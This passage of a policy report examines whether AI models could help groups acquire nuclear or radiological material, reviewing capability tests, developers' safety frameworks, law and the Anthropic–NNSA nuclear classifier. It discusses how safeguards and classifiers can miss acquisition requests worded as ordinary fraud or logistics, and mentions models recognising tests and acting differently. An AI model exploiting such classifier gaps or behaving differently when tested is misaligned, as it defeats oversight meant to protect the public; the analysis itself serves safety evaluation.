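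Cybersecurity tests measure planning more objectively, because a program can check whether an attack worked. The testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra ten long attack scenarios in a simulated setting. The model solved nine of them at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is a large improvement in carrying out long sequences of steps. But a model attacking software gets immediate feedback and can try again, while thieves who fail at a nuclear site usually can't. A model that solves a problem 59% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

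Some of OpenAI's other tests measure how safely a model responds, which is easily confused with how capable it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with planning a violent attack or committing fraud. It also improved on tests about violence and self-harm in which the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. This is encouraging because requests for help with acquiring nuclear material often look just as innocent one at a time. But OpenAI doesn't report separate results for nuclear theft, and a model that declines more requests could be better or worse at planning when it does help.

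### Persuasion

The nearest evidence on insider recruitment is about persuasion, which OpenAI also tested in o1. People compared o1's arguments with replies from users of an online debating forum, and o1 did better than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies. Other tests were simulated games in which o1 tried to trick GPT-4o, another AI model, into donating money or saying a particular word.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe.

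Donating, however, is legal and can make the donor feel good, whereas an employee who helps steal uranium risks prison and possibly many people's lives. The recruiter also has to find the right employee first and keep that person's loyalty for months. A canvasser can be turned down without losing anything, but a recruiter may lose everything if an employee refuses and calls security.

Some invented numbers show how much that last difference matters. Suppose a group approaches employees one by one, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of reporting the approach and otherwise ignores it. The group continues until somebody agrees or reports it. Its chance of success is:

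0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.048

If an AI model tripled the chance that an employee agrees, the result would be:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20) = 0.13

The plot would still fail 87% of the time, but it would succeed 2.7 times as often. So the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would be serious if it applied to recruiting insiders, but would make almost no difference if it applied only to requests that people don't much mind granting. Their experiment can't show which is true, and neither can the record of thefts, because the known insiders mostly recruited themselves.

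### A trial that could measure acquisition help

Gupta and colleagues compared attack plans made with and without a language model, but they did not measure help with acquiring material separately from help with the rest of the plot. A trial that did could use harmless stand-in tasks, as biologists already do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms.

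For nuclear material, the stand-ins would replace the site and the material with fictional ones:

| Kind of help | Harmless stand-in | What the graders record |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice and theft planning | Invented documents about several fictional warehouses that store an ordinary valuable | Whether the plan would survive defences known only to the graders |
| Insider recruitment | Actors playing employees of a fictional company | Whether each employee agrees, refuses or reports the approach |
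| Deceptive procurement | Applications to a mock licensing office for an invented product | Whether experienced officials approve them |
| Contact with sellers | A simulated market with real sellers, swindlers and undercover police | Whom the participant ends up dealing with |
| Transport past detection | Paperwork for an invented restricted product at a mock customs office | Whether the officers pick out the shipment |

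The last task deliberately leaves out radiation detectors, since anything participants learned about them could help a real smuggler. The recruitment task is the weakest of the five, because an actor risks nothing by agreeing to take part in a crime.

The trial would need at least three randomly assigned groups: a control group with a search engine and ordinary software, a group with a model that has its normal safeguards, and a group with the same model without refusals. Suppose that 20% of the control group succeeded, 25% of those with the safeguarded model and 40% of those with the unrestricted one. AI would then have doubled the success rate, and refusals would have prevented three-quarters of that rise. A developer needs both figures to rank one kind of help against another. The same trial with a harmless engineering project of similar difficulty would give a rough equivalent for design.

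A small trial that found no effect would rule out only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 in each. OpenAI's nine experts could look for alarming answers, but their work could not have been used to measure uplift.

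The participants should also resemble the people a developer is worried about. Small teams with a few weeks and some relevant experience would be better than students working alone for an afternoon, who would show little about an organised group with months to prepare. Teams would also cost far more than students, and if each team counted as one result, getting 80 results per group would take 80 teams per group.

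Plans are harder to grade than exams because a language model writes fluently, so a plan written with its help may look better than it is. Retired security managers, licensing officials and customs officers should judge whether each plan would have worked, without knowing which group produced it. At least two of them should grade each plan by criteria fixed beforehand, because qualified people can disagree about how dangerous an answer is, as with the four o1 conversations whose high ratings were lowered after review.

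Refusals and models' ability to recognise tests both complicate the results. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of biology questions, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This gap is a good reason to include a version of the model without refusals. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. An obviously fictional warehouse could lead a model to help more or less freely than it would with a real one. Designers could make the documents more realistic, but that would also make the exercise more useful as training for a thief.

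Because of that trade-off, the organisers would need to set a rule for what to withhold before anyone sees the results. They could commit to publishing the number of participants, the success rate of each group and the share of help that refusals prevented. They would withhold the successful plans, the conversations with the model and the graders' explanations of what worked. If the trial found a large effect, they would tell the developer first and allow a fixed period to repair the safeguards, perhaps a few weeks, given how quickly OpenAI responded to SecureBio. They would then publish the overall figures even if the developer objected. A government reviewer could remove sensitive details but could not suppress the main result, because if anyone could suppress an unfavourable result, outsiders would know as little as they do now.

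## What developers' written policies forbid and what they rank first

AI companies publish two kinds of document that affect how they handle nuclear requests. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities the company looks for, how it tests for them, and what protections it adds when a model has them. A company can ban the use of its models to help steal uranium without ever testing whether they could help, so a ban is poor evidence that the company treats the risk as a priority.

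### What the usage rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using the company's products to design, produce, test or acquire nuclear weapons or their precursors. The policy doesn't define "precursors", but the word almost certainly covers highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Another rule forbids acquiring weapons illegally, or evading licensing and export controls to get them. Asking Anthropic's models for help with stealing fissile material therefore breaks the rules.

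However, Anthropic's examples of "weapons-critical technology" are fissile material production, enrichment and device design, none of which involves stealing, buying or smuggling existing material. The first two are mainly problems for governments, and the third is design help. Examples don't limit a rule, but they may influence what staff think of when they turn the rule into training data for refusals or a classifier.

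Other rules cover parts of a theft without naming nuclear material. Anthropic bans falsified documents, including licences and government papers, which covers much deceptive procurement. It also bans social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up access or information, which covers some approaches to an insider but probably not a plain offer of money. The infrastructure rules forbid disrupting power grids and interfering with military bases, but a quiet theft from a civilian storage site might not disrupt anything. A ban on dealing in illicitly acquired goods covers buying from a thief. The only rule specific to smuggling is the one on export controls, which concerns weapons. A general ban on breaking the law covers the rest.

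Anthropic's written policies forbid all five kinds of acquisition help, but its response may depend on which rule a request seems to break. Forging a licence to hold a radioactive source breaks the same rule on documents as forging a licence to sell alcohol, and a reviewer may not see the difference if the user leaves out what the licence is for. Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to closing the account, so a nuclear request that looks like petty fraud could get a mild response.

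The policy also affects people who work in nuclear security. The verification programmes Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. A national regulator might be able to negotiate such a contract, but a security manager at a private plant has no obvious similar option.

Other companies describe their nuclear refusals mostly in terms of building weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company builds safeguards against "high-risk queries related to building weapons" and tests how well its models refuse them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says the model was instructed to decline requests showing clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, with extra emphasis on the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) or cyber weapons. The same instructions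 covered violent crime, fraud and hacking, so they would apply to many thefts.

The "clear intent" condition is a sensible way to avoid refusing curious people, and xAI explains that a model often sees too little context to tell curiosity from malice. But the condition is a weak safeguard against helping someone acquire nuclear material, because a person who wants a convincing letter to a supplier has no reason to mention a bomb. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main refusal test, but all of those requests showed clear intent.

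### OpenAI's five criteria

Safety frameworks deal with priority more directly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers that had published such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's is the most useful on nuclear risk because it sets out criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework, for choosing which risks to follow closely, and explains why nuclear risk is not one of them.

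OpenAI calls the risks it follows most closely "tracked categories". It measures them before each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a set level of ability. To qualify, a risk must meet all five criteria in the table. The last column applies these criteria to assistance with acquiring fissile material, an assessment OpenAI has not made publicly.

| Criterion | What it requires | Help with acquiring fissile material |
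|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI model to severe harm | Met if a model can help with theft or purchase, which physical security makes uncertain |
| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the potential for harm | Partly met, since testers could use stand-in tasks but not secret details of real sites |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met if a bomb explodes in a city |
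| Net new | An outcome that this kind of actor could not achieve, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Unknown, because nobody has measured it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can undo | Met by an explosion, but not by a theft |

Whether nuclear theft meets the last criterion depends on how much of what follows the theft is counted. The police may still recover the material, as they did in Prague and Tbilisi. But there is a similar gap between getting a pathogen and releasing it, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. The "net new" criterion is harder to meet. Smirnov stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium without any AI model, so a theft of that size would not be new, but it would be new for a group with no insiders of its own to steal enough material for a bomb.

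OpenAI's first framework tracked nuclear risk as part of a single CBRN category. In April 2025, version 2 kept biological and chemical risk as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a lower tier called "research categories". OpenAI promises to study how harms in this tier might come about, develop better tests and publish summaries where it can, but it doesn't promise to measure these risks before each release.

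OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria nuclear risk failed, but it gives several reasons for the move. It writes that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working weapon is substantial and classified. It also cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Because of the resources required and the legal controls, it says, nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

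OpenAI puts more weight on the scarcity of expertise than Bunn and Wier do. If OpenAI is right, that is a reason to keep guarding against help with weapon design.

OpenAI's definition of the research category still includes acquisition. It covers a model that could "enable or significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without detection, a condition that fits theft and smuggling well. OpenAI therefore treats access to nuclear material both as part of the danger and as a reason the danger is smaller.

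The company handles biology differently. It tests acquisition as a separate stage and also checks whether a model can use tools for tasks such as ordering precursor materials online. Some of this difference is justified, because laboratories order biological supplies all the time and a model with a web browser could place an order, while nobody sells highly enriched uranium online.

That reason doesn't apply to radioactive sources, which licensed companies order and GAO's investigators managed to buy. A dirty bomb also requires no fissile material, so the barrier OpenAI puts first is irrelevant to the radiological half of the category it moved. Severity would be a better reason for giving radiological weapons a low priority, because a dirty bomb is unlikely to kill thousands of people. Within its research, OpenAI does rank nuclear risk above radiological risk by severity.

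Version 2 is still in use. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company used Version 2 in August to decide that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### xAI, Google and Anthropic

xAI was the most explicit about not testing. In August 2025 it wrote that it did not evaluate Grok 4's radiological or nuclear abilities and considered the risk low because of the existing controls against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments restrict the relevant information, it argued, so models are less likely to learn it in training. The raw ingredients are also hard to get because of "extensive monitoring and controls". As a further precaution, the instructions given to the model covered nuclear and radiological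 weapons. For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, xAI tested the model's knowledge and added separate filters.

The argument about restricted information is reasonable for bomb design, though a model that is good at physics might work some things out from public science. The argument is much weaker for theft, because much information about civilian sites is public and the skills needed to write a false application or plan a robbery are not secret.

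Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts all CBRN threats in one category, which covers a model's help with their "development, preparation, and/or execution". "Preparation" presumably includes getting the material, although Google doesn't mention acquisition. A model reaches the critical level if, in Google's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether a rival's model offers the same help.

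Whether Google tests acquisition therefore depends on its scenarios, which it doesn't describe in the framework. If a scenario begins with a group that has no nuclear material, the testers have to consider how the group would get it. If every scenario begins in a laboratory, a model could become very good at planning thefts without getting closer to the threshold. Version 3.1, which replaced the September 2025 version, also added a lower level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. This could make dirty bombs more relevant.

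When deciding how strong the safeguards should be, Google may also consider how often people have attempted related misuse. This makes sense for common crimes, but for nuclear terrorism, a low count would justify lighter safeguards under this approach even though it is weak evidence of what a determined group could do with a better model.

Anthropic used to have the clearest threshold for nuclear acquisition. In May 2025, the company described it as a model's ability to help people who have a basic scientific background with "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". A few weeks earlier, it had added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes.

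Anthropic removed both thresholds when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two weapons thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons. The first still includes help to "create/obtain" weapons, but no longer nuclear ones. Another threshold, for AI that automates research, gives weapons development as an example of a field where very fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests that threshold only on AI research.

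The policy's change log calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with it, says the company concentrates on a few especially salient catastrophic risks and that other risks matter too. The August report has the same chemical and biological focus, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

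Severity may be a better explanation than the scarcity of nuclear material for putting biology first. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in 2025, it focused first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. In its current policy, it uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. One crude nuclear device could kill an enormous number of people and still fall short of that level of harm. This reasoning would justify putting biology first even if uranium were easy to steal.

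### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. One way a model could contribute is by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

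The legal definition does not mention acquisition, although a lawyer could argue that "creation" of the bomb naturally includes getting the uranium. The words "expert-level assistance" are harder to apply to acquisition. Correcting an error in a bomb design is clearly expert help, but writing a polite letter to a licensing office may require no nuclear expertise, even if it contributes more to the plot. The definition therefore fits design help better than some kinds of acquisition help.

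The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess CBRN risk, along with cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its description of CBRN risk includes making it much easier for malicious actors to acquire the relevant weapons or materials. But the Code gives companies considerable freedom in designing their tests and doesn't require a separate test for nuclear theft.

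Both sets of rules have led companies to write about nuclear risk in documents separate from those that set out their own priorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the rules, closely follows the Code's wording. It covers attacks made easier by help with the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". The word "materials" makes clear that this includes uranium that nobody has yet made into a weapon. The framework's threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A dirty bomb in a business district could plausibly cross the lower threshold through cleanup costs and lost property.

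The broad definition has little effect further down, where OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of CBRN ability. The second tier covers help with known biological or chemical threats. The third covers help with new ones, or an AI system that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat. Skill at nuclear theft alone would not move a model out of the first tier. OpenAI adds that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and repeats its 2025 reasons concerning nuclear weapons.

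Anthropic's equivalent, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers nuclear and radiological threats. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic says the framework includes a tiered system for evaluating models against each category of risk. The company removed nuclear risk from the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains its voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, but still addresses that risk as a legal obligation. It has also worked with the US nuclear security agency on a nuclear classifier.

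| Document | Nuclear risk | Closest wording to acquisition | Threshold for nuclear ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Research category | "Access to a nuclear threat" | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Part of CBRN | "Acquisition" of weapons or materials | None, as the higher tiers describe biology and chemistry |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Part of CBRN | "Preparation" of a threat | Shared with the other CBRN threats |
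| xAI, Grok 4, August 2025 | Refused but not tested | "Development" of weapons | None |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | Not included | "Create/obtain", for chemical and biological weapons | None |

Under SB 53, companies can face monetary penalties if they don't keep the commitments in their frameworks, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but only where a company has promised to do something. OpenAI's specific promises on nuclear risk are to keep researching how that risk might arise and to consult national security experts. OpenAI could keep both without testing whether a model can help someone steal nuclear material.

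### Two uses of the same barrier

OpenAI and xAI cite the difficulty of getting nuclear material as a reason to give nuclear risk less attention than other dangers, such as biological ones. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, cites the same difficulty as a reason to concentrate on theft and sabotage. The two positions are compatible because the forum is comparing the different parts of a nuclear plot, rather than comparing nuclear weapons with other dangers.

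Both can be right, depending on how much AI helps people acquire material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI terrorists would cause an average of 10 deaths a year with nuclear weapons and 100 with biological ones. Suppose also that unrestricted AI would raise deaths from biological weapons by 50% and the chance of building a nuclear bomb from stolen material by 10%. The table shows the extra deaths per year from each kind of help on its own, assuming that refusals would be equally effective against all three.

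| Chance of acquiring material with AI | Acquisition help | Design help | Biological help | First priority | First among nuclear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 50 | Biology | Design |
| 1.5 times as high | 5 | 1 | 50 | Biology | Acquisition |
| 10 times as high | 90 | 1 | 50 | Nuclear | Acquisition |

The two positions are compatible in the middle row, where AI weakens the barrier enough to make help with acquisition more dangerous than help with design, but nuclear terrorism remains rarer and less deadly than biological terrorism. If AI has no effect on acquisition, a developer is right to give nuclear risk a low priority but has no reason to guard acquisition first. If AI makes acquisition ten times as likely, the scarcity of nuclear material no longer justifies the low priority. Help with design would then add 10 deaths a year instead of 1 when groups used AI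 for both acquisition and design, because ten times as many groups would have material.

The scarcity of nuclear material is therefore reassuring only if the material stays hard to get when people have AI. xAI's reasoning depends on this. Monitoring and controls make the material hard to get, but a model might help someone deceive the people who run those controls. A developer that doesn't test a model's nuclear abilities because the controls are strong won't find out whether the model weakens them.

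Developers can fairly reply that releasing a new model does not weaken guards, vaults or inspectors. Testing also takes scarce experts away from biology, where the danger is probably greater. A company could reasonably decide against a trial with hundreds of participants.

A company that gives this risk a low priority could still test each major new model on a few of the harmless stand-in tasks that a full trial would use. These tasks also avoid classified weapon design. A result no better than a search engine's would be evidence for the low ranking, while a much better one would justify a larger trial.

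The assumption also needs rechecking as models improve. In May 2026 OpenAI repeated its April 2025 sentence about physical barriers word for word. The sentence was still true, because uranium was no easier to find. But OpenAI's models had become much better at long, complicated tasks, and the sentence doesn't cover whether that makes uranium easier to get.

This reasoning doesn't work well for governments that can make their own fissile material. Specialised equipment, which OpenAI also mentions, is a more relevant obstacle for them. Anthropic's threshold for help to state weapons programmes lasted less than a year, and Google's critical level concerns actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic's usage policy, which gives enrichment and fissile material production as examples, now covers this danger more directly than any threshold in the table of frameworks.

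## How a nuclear classifier performs and whether filters could catch acquisition help

A ban on nuclear requests works only if the company can recognise them. The best public evidence on how well companies can do this comes from a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and published some of the test results.

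### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

NNSA staff began red teaming Anthropic's models in April 2024, first Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The testers could presumably draw on classified knowledge there to write questions and judge answers. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

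After about a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, features that distinguish worrying conversations about "nuclear weapons development" from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level the company could see, and Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the cycle.

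Anthropic then deployed the classifier as an experiment on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic describes the classifier as monitoring conversations and doesn't mention automatic blocking. Sampling limits what such a system can catch. If it checked 10% of conversations (an invented figure), it would have about a 9.5% chance of detecting any one harmful conversation, and about an 86% chance of detecting at least one of 20 if Anthropic sampled each one independently.

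Public accounts do not show whether the indicators include theft or smuggling. "Weapons development" could be read to cover getting the uranium, and in 2024 an NNSA official spoke to Axios of "nuclear or radiological risks", which is broader still. But NNSA and Anthropic have not published the list, with good reason, because offenders could learn from it what the classifier is meant to detect. The harmless subjects that Anthropic names also don't include any closely related to acquisition, such as guarding a site, screening its staff or shipping its material.

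### What the test figures mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't give the mix of prompts, but these three figures reveal it. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then all the mistakes were missed harmful prompts:

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so *h* = 0.73

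About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and only about 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the harmful ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, which is a good result from a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 81. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 3.7%. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 81 prompts are too few to support that. By the same reasoning, the share of harmful prompts the classifier misses could be roughly 3% to 9%.

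Even these ranges hold only if the prompts resembled real conversations and Anthropic hadn't already tuned the classifier on them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the final figures came from prompts that had also guided earlier corrections, they would overstate the classifier's accuracy. Axios also corrected its story, which had described the 5.2% of errors as harmless conversations labelled harmful, when they were harmful conversations the classifier missed. Of the two kinds of error, only false alarms can lead to a refusal or an account review for an innocent user.

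### When nearly every conversation is harmless

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but hardly any real conversations are. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, far fewer than the 3.7% that the test could not rule out. Out of 10 million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
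|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 flags (0.9%) would be correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 42 working weeks to review them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations. To support a claim that it met that rate, a test would need some 316,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

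Content moderators have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. Nuclear misuse is presumably much rarer, so the same false-positive rate would make a larger share of detections false.

The calculation may be too pessimistic because false alarms aren't spread evenly across conversations. A nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag a recipe or a holiday plan. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns nuclear subjects, that these include all the harmful ones, and that the 0.1% false-positive rate applies only to nuclear conversations. Ten million conversations would then produce about 10 false alarms alongside the 95 correct flags, so 90% of flags would be right. Even at a false-positive rate of 3.7%,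 21% would be right.

So the same classifier could be very useful or nearly useless, depending on whether something narrows down the traffic first. Filtering by subject works well for questions about bomb physics but badly for theft, because a request for a plan, a letter or a delivery route may not sound nuclear.

A classifier's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless conversation it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that watch for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it gave about 12 false alerts for every true one. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that look like attacks. Questions from a plant's security manager would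 be hard negatives for a classifier of acquisition help, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its 81 or so harmless prompts included any.

### False alarms during a crisis

Anthropic's classifier produced false alarms on real traffic. Events in the Middle East, probably the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second step, hierarchical summarisation, in which an automated system summarises flagged conversations and reviews several of them together. The added context allowed the system to correctly identify the conversations as harmless.

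A second step can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the example and kept 90% of the 95 correct flags, about 100 false alarms and 85 correct flags would remain, so nearly half would be right. These percentages are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published real ones. The step also has to notice something the classifier missed. A reviewer who sees many questions about Iran together can easily attribute them to the news, but no news story would explain a single odd question about a guard rota.

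Anthropic reports that some of its own red teamers set off the classifier without knowing it was running, and cites this as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. This is a fairer test than using prompts written to test the classifier, though the red teamers' prompts were also deliberately concerning. Anthropic's announcement gives no example of the classifier catching a real user trying to misuse Claude.

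On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) said the order might affect work on the classifier. Anthropic can run an existing classifier without the government's help. But adding theft and smuggling to it, or checking whether the indicators still suit stronger models, would require experts the company does not have.

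### What the critics say

Some specialists doubt that the classifier protects against much, including several whom Gault (2025) interviewed for *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theatre. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces under the same title, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. On this view, a red teamer's failure to get a dangerous answer may show only that the model lacked the information.

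Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, took the danger more seriously. He told Gault that he did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but he thought it wise to prepare because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He complained that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the classifier has achieved, and he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind.

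Anthropic replied to Khlaaf that much of its safety work involves building systems before they are needed, and that the classifier is an example. This is a reasonable answer about timing, especially as Anthropic's models have improved greatly since NNSA first tested them, but it doesn't address Stephenson's request. Anthropic could describe the kind of group it worries about, and the stage of a plot at which Claude might help, without revealing secrets. Readers would then know whether its concerns include a stolen shipment.

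Khlaaf's argument is strongest for weapon design details that governments have kept secret, and weaker where a capable model could work something out from published science. It hardly applies to acquisition help, because a false application or a plan to steal stored material requires no secret physics. If Khlaaf is right about design, that is a reason to focus the classifier on acquisition rather than switch it off.

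### Which category a theft falls into

A classifier catches what its instructions describe, and developers describe weapons in different ways. The instructions for a biological classifier in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) list "acquisition" and "evasion" among the kinds of guidance it should catch. *SalamahBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for Arabic language models, defines its category for nuclear and other indiscriminate weapons by their "creation or use". The biological wording, if adapted to nuclear weapons, would clearly cover a request for help buying stolen uranium, but a classifier using the *SalamahBench* definition might or might not flag it.

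Broad filters share a problem with usage policies, because a theft can match several categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that checks a user's prompt before it reaches the main model. Its rules have 2,940 subcategories, with separate policies for radiological and nuclear weapons, for property crime and theft, and for fraud and social engineering. Radiological and nuclear weapons are in the "critical" tier, which leaves little room for harmless exceptions, while fraud is only "moderate", with a broad allowance for legitimate use. A deceptive letter to a supplier of nuclear material could therefore be treated more leniently if the system classifies it as fraud.

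HaloGuard's training method could help. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, so the classifier can't rely on alarming words alone. Pairs for acquisition might match a plant manager's question about staff access with a thief's. On seven public test sets, the smaller version of HaloGuard still wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average. Those tests contain many borderline prompts, so the error rate on everyday traffic should be lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for most flags for a rare crime to be correct.

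Pairs also can't help when the two users would write the same words, because the text then doesn't show intent. Writing about misuse in general, GAO says that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions". Building security is one of the clearest examples.

### The five kinds of help compared

The kinds of acquisition help differ in who else asks for them, what distinguishes the harmful requests, and how often the user would have to mention anything nuclear.

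| Kind of help | Who asks legitimately | What signals harm | How specific to nuclear material | Safeguard that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice and theft planning | Security staff, regulators, researchers, journalists | Ranking real sites as targets, or combining details of one site for a break-in | Medium: the site is, the planning is not | A check on the model's answer, plus account review |
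| Insider recruitment | Managers, personnel officers, security trainers, novelists | Pressure or deception aimed at a real employee with access | Low | Refusal training on bribery and coercion, plus account review |
| Deceptive procurement | Licence applicants, suppliers, lawyers, regulators | An invented company, a forged document, a false purpose | High if the user names the material or licence, otherwise low | Classifier for named materials, and refusal to forge |
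| Contact with sellers | Police, researchers, journalists | A wish to buy or sell outside the licensed trade | High | Nuclear classifier |
| Transport past detection | Licensed carriers, customs officers, makers of detectors | A wish to avoid inspection rather than pass it | High for radiation detectors, low for ordinary smuggling | Nuclear classifier, plus verified access for officials |

A topic filter is best suited to requests for help contacting sellers. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to look for an unlicensed seller of uranium, so blocking these requests would inconvenience few people. The benefit may also be small, because past buyers and sellers often met undercover police or swindlers instead of each other. The filter is easy to add but not worth months of an expert's time.

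Questions about getting past radiation detectors are also easy to recognise, although customs officers and manufacturers discuss the same machines. Questions about concealment in general are harder to recognise. A question about an odd delivery route or a customs form reads the same whether the cargo is uranium, cigarettes or a museum loan, so a nuclear classifier would probably not flag it.

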